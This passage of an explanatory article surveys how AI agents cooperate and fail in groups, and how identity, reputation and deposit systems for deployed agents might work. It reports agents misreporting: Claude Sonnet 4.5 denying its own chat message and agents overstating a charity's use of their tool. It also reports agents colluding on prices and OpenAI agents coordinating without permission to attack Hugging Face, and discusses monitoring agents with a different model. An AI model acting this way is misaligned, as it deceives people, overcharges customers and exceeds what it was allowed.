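A second test required agents to believe a lone voice. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members also held private facts that should have decided the matter the other way. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36%. One coin toss for the whole group would have been right half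 the time. (If each of the four tossed a separate coin, the right option would win a majority 31% of the time, so the best of these other groups did little better than that.)

Making agents more trusting would improve one of these results and worsen the other. Suppose an agent hears a claim that nobody else confirms and believes it with probability *w*. The agent is wrong with probability *w* if the claim is a lie and 1 − *w* if it is a true fact that only one member knows, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

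To do better at both, the agent has to trust some sources more than others. Suppose other scouts have confirmed all of Ana's last ten reports but only six of Bob's. The beta formula for seller ratings puts Ana's reliability at 11/12, or 92%, and Bob's at 7/12, or 58%. The agent can then act on Ana's unconfirmed claim and check Bob's first. This would solve only part of the hidden-fact problem, because the member who knows the fact must also mention it and keep arguing for it after the others have agreed on something else, which human groups often fail to do too.

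Independent work has found the same tendency to give in to consensus. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated discussions led by a moderator, in which the majority tended to prevail even when the moderator initially disagreed. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards when another agent, which the experiment presented as an authority, preferred something else.

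The AI Village provides examples from a less controlled setting. AI Digest, a research initiative, started it with four agents and has expanded it to 27, which run on models from several companies. The agents share a group chat and work on common goals for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what Kozobarich saw there as an outside observer. Her account gives examples of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

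For one project, the agents built a computer game while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. A DeepSeek agent converted irregular indentation in GPT-5's code into a string of Es and Gs, which it took for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the message with its timestamp, but Sonnet kept denying it. Some agents could not find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

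The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Agents in the Village regularly shorten their memories to save space, which tends to keep conclusions but not the doubts about them, so a false accusation can outlast its correction.

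False praise persisted in the same way. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking people's eligibility for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and eventually told other people that Heifer's staff were using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

### Do more capable models cooperate better?

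Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Some of its own results appear to contradict this. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, newer models coped better with the liar, and Anthropic says that performance on the hidden-fact test rose with intelligence.

However, the hidden-fact test is also the best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. Models that could solve the problem almost every time on their own failed in at least 64% of episodes when they worked in groups. They lacked a way to get the facts from each other, which a test of a single model would not have revealed.

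A programming experiment also gave mixed results. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a fantasy game together, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these made it into the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, worked on the same files and still got their changes accepted.

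Agents cooperated more easily when they did not depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing what they learned on a forum. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned place alone. The group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the places that both methods covered, the cost per flaw was similar. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the group found flaws that the separate agents missed.

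Newer Claude models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, and comparing half a dozen models from one company cannot separate the effects of the two. Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that greater ability does not guarantee cooperation, but not the stronger claim that ability makes no difference. Understanding that a rival has different orders probably takes some intelligence, and the weakest models in the conflict test were the worst at it, but the same intelligence also helps a model lock its rivals out sooner.

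### Sellers that keep prices high

Cooperation between sellers can mean overcharging customers. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where all paid a wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

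The repeated-game calculation shows when such an agreement can last. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of 1 per round, so each gets 1/*n*. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly the whole profit once, but then the others start a price war and nobody earns anything. If another round follows with probability δ, keeping to the agreement is worth 1/[*n*(1 − δ)]. It pays to keep to it when this is at least 1, that is, when

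δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Larger cartels should therefore be harder to sustain, but still possible when the sellers expect to meet many times.

Anthropic reports that agents with no direct way to communicate still colluded by reading a public list of offers and matching each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also arrive at the same price if they competed fiercely, but that price would be close to cost. Stronger evidence is a price that stays well above cost even though any one seller could win every customer by undercutting it. The public list also helps a cartel by showing immediately who has broken the agreement.

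In a similar market, Huang and colleagues found collusion much less often. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10, played for ten rounds and could send each other messages along with their prices. No prompt mentioned agreeing on prices. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with the basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, profit-seeking character.

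The sellers colluded in four of 15 runs, which shows that collusion can arise without instructions. The cause is unclear because each prompt was run only five times, and the difference between a prompt with no cases and one with three could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the danger will grow as agents become more capable, but their experiment varied only the prompt, so it is weak support for that claim. They also call the collusion tacit, meaning that it involved no explicit agreement, although the sellers could talk to each other.

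In another of their experiments, direct reciprocity worked against an outsider. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for one computer with two jobs each. Cheap computing time would run out after 20 hours, enough for only two of them to finish both. An agent that had just completed a job could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. C moved A forward in four trials and B in the other two. One C agent wrote that "by reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance".

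When such a favour was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish. With a fee of $80 per favour, the alliance broke up earlier because A had no reason to pay for another one. Across these experiments, instructions to be fair or avoid collusion often failed when the rules still made collusion profitable. A designer may therefore do better by changing the price of a favour than by adding a warning to the prompt.

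### When copies make the same choice

Anthropic's sellers may have found it easy to match prices because they were copies of the same model. Copies in similar situations tend to do similar things, even when they have a huge range of options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of the project the same name. When agents had to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

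This similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

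Suppose each of three sellers keeps its price high with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all three do so only 51% of the time (0.8³). If they are perfect copies in identical situations, they all make the same choice, so the cartel holds 80% of the time. Copies can also guess each other's prices without communicating.

Now suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of overusing a shared server, which fails if four or more do. If the agents decide independently, the server fails 1.3% of the time. If they are perfect copies, either none of them overuses it or all ten do, and it fails 10% of the time. In both cases, an average of one agent in ten overuses the server.

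Copies therefore tend to all cooperate or all defect. According to the argument for superrationality, they should cooperate, but nothing guarantees that they will. If their shared reasoning leads them to defect, no cooperators are left to restrain the others or restart cooperation.

Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies. It also suggests that a central forum could let agents agree on good practices, such as how often to send requests. Such a forum could work for the shared server, but the sellers used their private channel for much the same purpose.

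Similarity between agents also makes oversight harder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently in a security test coordinated without permission and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do so too. He therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

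### Votes and complaints on Moltbook

Anthropic says that agents enter markets with no reputation to lose, but none of its experiments compared agents with and without reputations, so we can't tell from them whether missing reputations caused the failures. Moltbook is a useful comparison because its agents had public records. The forum opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote each other's contributions up or down, and each has a running score called karma.

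The largest of the studies here suggests that agents hardly used these tools against bad conduct. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. The comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total. Posts received 19,340, about 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. (Software did most of the labelling, by comparing each text with a smaller set that people had labelled, so individual labels may be wrong.)

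An agent's karma on Moltbook revealed little about its conduct. The account with the most karma had made four posts. Most agents also had little reason to care about their karma, because Moltbook offered no reward for taking part and few agents stayed long. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone silent at least two days before the study ended. Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, so an agent would rarely have met another again after treating it badly.

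Some agents objected to bad conduct. In February, automated posts for creating a digital token flooded the forum, reaching 96% of all posts on one day. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of those posts were complaints. Among 30 communities that had received token posts and discussed them, 21 produced at least one complaint.

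Feng and colleagues describe this as agents enforcing norms, which goes too far. The forum had nearly 600,000 token posts, about 2,000 for every complaint, and a complaint carried no penalty for the spammer. The study does not show that any spammer stopped because of a complaint.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) reported that posts containing instructions drew more warnings than other posts. This cannot show that agents rebuked dangerous advice, because they identified both instructions and warnings by keywords. A post counted as containing instructions if it included words such as "use" or "should", so a harmless recipe could qualify, and a reply counted as a warning if it included words such as "risky". The study also had only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts.

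Moltbook's operators had more influence on behaviour than the agents' votes did. Many agents fetched a checklist from the site every half hour and carried it out. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Advice to upvote good contributions had little effect for weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues say it worked once it became a checklist step, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

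They also credit a new rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community with an 83% fall in such posts, but most of that fall came from a simultaneous drop in total posting. Cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts went only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The cap on new agents, which the site could enforce directly, is much better evidence that strict limits work.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and journalists who found that people could post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement, reasoning that an agent following its schedule should post at regular intervals and that human prompting would disrupt the pattern. Among 9,838 agents with at least five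 posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look independent, 54.8% were so irregular that Li suspected human involvement, and the rest fell in between.

Irregular timing is an imperfect sign that a person is controlling an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents near the end of their study kept irregular hours, yet many of these acted several times a minute, which suggests automatic scripts. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again, gives Li's method some support. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after service resumed, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, as expected if people were actively running them.

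Even agents that posted on schedule were following their owners' wishes to some extent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also reports that people got around the check meant to keep humans out and ran spam campaigns. If an owner has told an agent to post spam, other agents can vote it down or argue with it, but the owner may never notice.

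## Identity and reputation records for deployed agents

An agent's karma on Moltbook belonged to an account, and the account's owner could change everything about the agent using it overnight. Every reputation system for deployed agents faces this problem. A plumber's name, memory and bank account normally stay with one body, so a bad review helps predict the quality of the plumber's next job and also costs the plumber money. An owner can copy, reset or replace a software agent, and a bad review may then neither help predict the quality of its next job nor cost it anything.

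### What a review is about

Suppose Carla runs a translation agent called Quill that has 200 reviews, all good. She starts 50 copies under the same account. Every copy can show customers the 200 reviews, even one that Carla has told to save money by skipping difficult passages. She then clears the copies' memories. The reviews remain, but the copies have lost the record of a free correction that Quill promised a customer. Finally, the company that supplies Quill's underlying model replaces it with a new version, but Quill keeps the same name, owner and instructions.

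The beta formula for seller ratings gives an idea of how much the new model matters. After 200 good reviews, the formula puts the chance of a good job at 201/202, or 99.5%. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the change has made the old reviews worthless, in which case Quill is a newcomer with an estimate of 50%. The chance of a good job is then

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 94.6%.

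The expected failure rate has gone from 0.5% to 5.4%, about eleven times as high, although nobody has complained.

A record meant to predict an agent's conduct should follow whatever produces that conduct, mainly the model, its instructions and its tools. If the aim is to discourage bad conduct, the record should follow whoever loses money when it gets worse. In the plumber's case, the same person produces the conduct and loses the money, but in Quill's case the two are separate.

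| Record attached to | What it predicts | Who loses from a bad record | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Tendencies that all copies share | The developer and everyone who uses the model | A new version |
| **Running copy** | That copy's next job | Nobody, unless its operator cares | A reset or shutdown |
| **Account** | Little, if the owner can change the agent | The account's owner | A sale or a new account |
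| **Operator** | How carefully the operator runs its agents | The operator | A new company or a hidden owner |

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term agent instance for a model running for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They note that instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes treating the program itself as the identity and tying it to an operator through a biometric check. Customers could then detect that someone had swapped the program. But even a harmless correction to the program would change its identity, and a program that calls a model on another company's server can start behaving differently while its identity stays the same.

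A record that names the operator and lists the model version used for each job would avoid most of these problems. Customers could give old reviews less weight after an update, and Carla could not use the update to shed her earlier reviews.

### Domains and wallets

The systems that agents already use to exchange messages and make payments identify them in much simpler ways. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol started by Google, lets agents find each other and send messages. An A2A agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and how to reach it, stored at a standard address on a website. The agent's identity therefore depends on a web domain, and whoever controls the domain can change the agent behind the card.

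In x402, a scheme led by Coinbase for paying through ordinary web requests, the parties are wallets, accounts that anyone can create and control with a secret key. A payment proves that somebody held the key, but not who. Several agents can also share one wallet, so Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, could not always tell which agent had received a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds a mandate that the user signs to show what the agent may buy. This links a purchase to a person's permission but doesn't show whether the seller is honest.

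These systems leave users to decide whom to trust. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004* as an extension of A2A for dealings between strangers, noting that A2A operated within organisational boundaries and assumed that the two agents trusted each other. The extension doesn't solve the problem of model updates, though. In the proposal's public discussion, also titled *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that neither A2A nor the new standard made the language model part of an agent's signature.

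### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public record that many computers maintain together. Ethereum can also run small programs, called contracts, that add to the record. ERC-8004 defines three contracts, one each for identity, reputation and validation.

Carla registers Quill by using the identity contract to create a numbered token. The token points to a file with Quill's name, a description and the addresses where other agents can reach it. She can also link a wallet for payments after proving that she controls it. Nobody tests whether Quill can translate, and Ethereum's specification states that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

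Carla can sell the token, and Quill's reviews go with it. The documentation for Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts adapted for another blockchain, explains that a sale clears the linked wallet, so the buyer must prove control of a new one. This stops payments from going to the wrong person but doesn't warn customers that the reviews describe somebody else's work.

After a job, Bob's agent can rate Quill by submitting a number to the reputation contract. It can attach two labels to show what the number measures, and a link to a file with details such as a payment receipt. The contract stops Carla and anyone she has authorised to manage Quill from rating it. Bob's agent can withdraw its feedback later, but the entry stays on the record, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can add a reply, for example to show that Carla gave a refund.

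Under earlier versions of the standard, when Quill accepted the job, it had to authorise Bob's agent to leave feedback, which gave Quill some say over who could review it. The current contracts no longer require this, so anyone with a wallet can rate an agent they have never dealt with. The contracts also have no official score. A user who wants an average has to choose which reviewers to include, and the designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

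If reviews are not enough, Carla can ask a validator to check a particular job. She publishes a link to the work and its digital fingerprint, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job, with its own money at risk if it lies. It could also check a certificate from special hardware that shows which program ran, or a mathematical proof that a certain model produced the output. Either could reveal that Carla had swapped the model, but the right model can still produce a bad translation.

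The identity and reputation contracts have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. They were on more than twenty networks by September, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from a company that sells blockchain services to developers. The standard was still a draft, and the official release left out the validation contract, which was meant for high-stakes work, because its designers were reworking it. Another draft, ERC-8294, would let users ask for several validators run by different operators, according to *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026).

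### Mostly empty names and false reviews

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three of the busiest networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Valid file that lists a service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Reviews** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
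| **Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of posting a review** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed any service. Most of the others were empty registrations or had files that listed no service. Registration counts are therefore a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

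To find Sybils, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet had first received money and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to a common source. This evidence is indirect because people who first withdraw money from the same exchange can also share a source, so the flagged reviewers may include some honest ones. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores and labels, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 normally uses.

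Some of the false reviews were negative. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money because of the reviews. Little money was at stake, since the median agent whose payments they could trace on Base had received about 70 cents.

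A cheat could do more damage once larger sums are involved. Suppose an agent has four reviews averaging 80 and wants an average of 90. The contract accepts almost any number, so one review of 130 is enough:

(4 × 80 + 130)/5 = 90.

If the contract capped reviews at 100, the agent would need four perfect reviews, which would cost about one cent on Base. A single review of about −155,000 would also have lowered the average of the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to 0.

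Some averages are meaningless even when nobody is cheating. On Base, 732 entries labelled "revenues" averaged about 1,640, apparently because people were recording income instead of a rating. On Ethereum, entries labelled "review" mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, proof of payment and a limit on the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. A median prevents one absurd number from deciding the result, but five reviews of 100 and four of 80 would still produce a median of 100. Proof of payment could add only transaction fees to the price of cheating, because Carla could pay Quill from a second wallet and get the money back. A limit for each funding source would be more effective, though someone would have to notice when a cheat began using several sources.

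### Tying an agent to a person

The surest way to deter the use of false names is to find out who is behind them. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities look up the driver after an accident without revealing the driver's name to passers-by. An agent could carry an identifier that a trusted organisation would link to its operator when there was a good reason. The identifier could also link an agent to any helper agents it had created, so that Carla couldn't avoid blame by splitting a harmful job among them.

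Official and commercial interest in such systems has grown. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, joined a project in July to build a lasting record of who stands behind each agent.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on two existing web standards. A decentralised identifier is a name whose holder can prove ownership of it without a central register. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, such as "this agent has passed a medical translation test". An agent's reputation could then consist partly of credentials from different organisations. *Virtual Agent Economies* also raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered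 agents, so that expelling an agent from the register would keep it out of the market.

A credential's reliability depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from certification. Untrustworthy agents would have the same reason to seek a lenient certifier.

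Privacy is a stronger objection to identity binding itself. A leaked list of operators could expose whistleblowers or show criminals which agents have access to valuable accounts. A public blockchain adds to the danger because its entries are permanent. If a law firm's agent reviewed a translator and attached proof of payment, competitors might work out whom the firm had hired. Keeping names with a trusted intermediary reduces this risk, but the intermediary then becomes an attractive target.

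Whoever runs the register would also gain power over the market. ERC-8004 is meant to avoid this, and Singh argues that identity and reputation are useful only if no trading partner controls them. However, the Chain.Love version has an owner and upgradeable contracts, so somebody may be able to change the rules after agents have joined. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, another participant objected that a single official register would force everyone to find agents in the same way. If the law banned unregistered agents, an honest operator expelled by mistake would go out of business, and a large company might lobby for entry requirements that its smaller rivals could not afford.

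Identity checks, reputation records and deposits don't seem worth the trouble when an agent is ordering a pizza. Identity checks make more sense when an agent can do serious harm, and a deposit may be enough for tasks with a risk in between.

### Penalties and deposits

Exclusion, the simplest penalty, requires somebody to control who may enter. This is possible under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where organisations share an environment under agreed rules. On open networks, nobody has that power. Expelling Quill's account would have little effect on Carla if she could open another for free. Expelling Carla herself would give her a reason to supervise all her agents, but would also exclude those that had done nothing wrong.

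Withdrawing a credential affects the operator if customers insist on seeing it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that verifiable credentials have the advantage that others can check them without contacting the issuer. But a customer who never contacts the issuer will not learn that a credential has been withdrawn, so credentials need to expire quickly or customers need an up-to-date list of withdrawn ones.

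*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding signed records of misconduct, called negative credentials, and letting agents offer their reputation as security for a loan. But the proposal also lets an agent create a new identity as soon as it starts running, so an agent could escape a negative credential by changing its name, a practice known as whitewashing. A reputation is also poor security if it is cheap to rebuild. At the median price on Base, 200 false reviews cost 54 cents.

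A money deposit avoids this difficulty because it is at risk from the first job and does not depend on a name. As with the fines for stealing water, if cheating gains the operator *g* and has a probability *p* of detection, the deposit *D* deters it only when

*D* > *g*/*p*.

If Carla saves $40 by having Quill skip difficult passages, and customers notice half the time, the deposit must be more than $80. If they notice only one time in ten, it must be more than $400.

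An honest operator gets the deposit back, and locking up $80 for a week at 5% annual interest costs about 8 cents. Wrong verdicts cost much more, an average of $1.60 per job if 2% of honest jobs end in a lost deposit. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 48 percentage points, so the deposit has to exceed $83 to deter it.

A shared deposit is dangerous when an agent can be copied. If the same $80 covers ten jobs that Quill's copies do at once, cheating on all of them saves Carla $400 and costs her at most $80. Each job needs its own deposit, or customers need a way to stop Quill from taking on more work than the deposit can cover. *AgentValve* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in ERC-8004's reputation scores, which place no limit on how much a buyer can risk on an agent with a high score.

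In the *ERC-8004* discussion, a developer described a deposit system for computing jobs that was already running. The customer pays into escrow, and the agent that does the job locks up a deposit when it accepts. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which takes 11 rounds for a job with four billion steps, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This works for a calculation that gives the same answer every time. A disagreement about a translation can't be narrowed to a single step, so a person or another model would have to judge it, and either could make mistakes.

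Deposits also favour operators with money. An $80 deposit would be absurd for the median agent on Base, which had earned less than a dollar in total. Newcomers could start with small jobs that need only small deposits, but a job where cheating is hard to detect needs a large deposit even if it pays little.

Deposits and public records can also strengthen cartels. Suppose three sellers agree on a high price, and each puts down a deposit that it loses if it undercuts the others. Because prices are public, undercutting is almost certain to be detected (*p* is close to 1), so the deposit only has to be slightly larger than the profit from one round of undercutting. Permanent identities would help the sellers recognise each other in other markets, and since ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose their own labels, they could rate each other for loyalty to the agreement. A competition authority could read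 the same records, which may be one advantage of keeping them public.

Legal liability can reach an operator's other assets when the deposit is too small. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act did not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeded its instructions. Ordinary law still applies to operators, however. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The airline was easy to identify and able to pay, but an operator that is anonymous or has no money has much less to fear from a court. Liability therefore works best when combined with identity binding, insurance or a deposit.

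None of these penalties changes the model. Quill might keep skipping passages after Carla has lost her deposit, unless she changes its instructions or switches to a better model. If the fault is in the model, only its developer can correct it for all the other operators too, by retraining it. The developer has a reason to do this if complaints mention the model and customers start to avoid it, but if the record named only Quill's account, Carla would get the blame. Retraining can also introduce new faults, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude to resist hostile agents, so Quill's earlier reviews, good or bad, should count for less afterwards.
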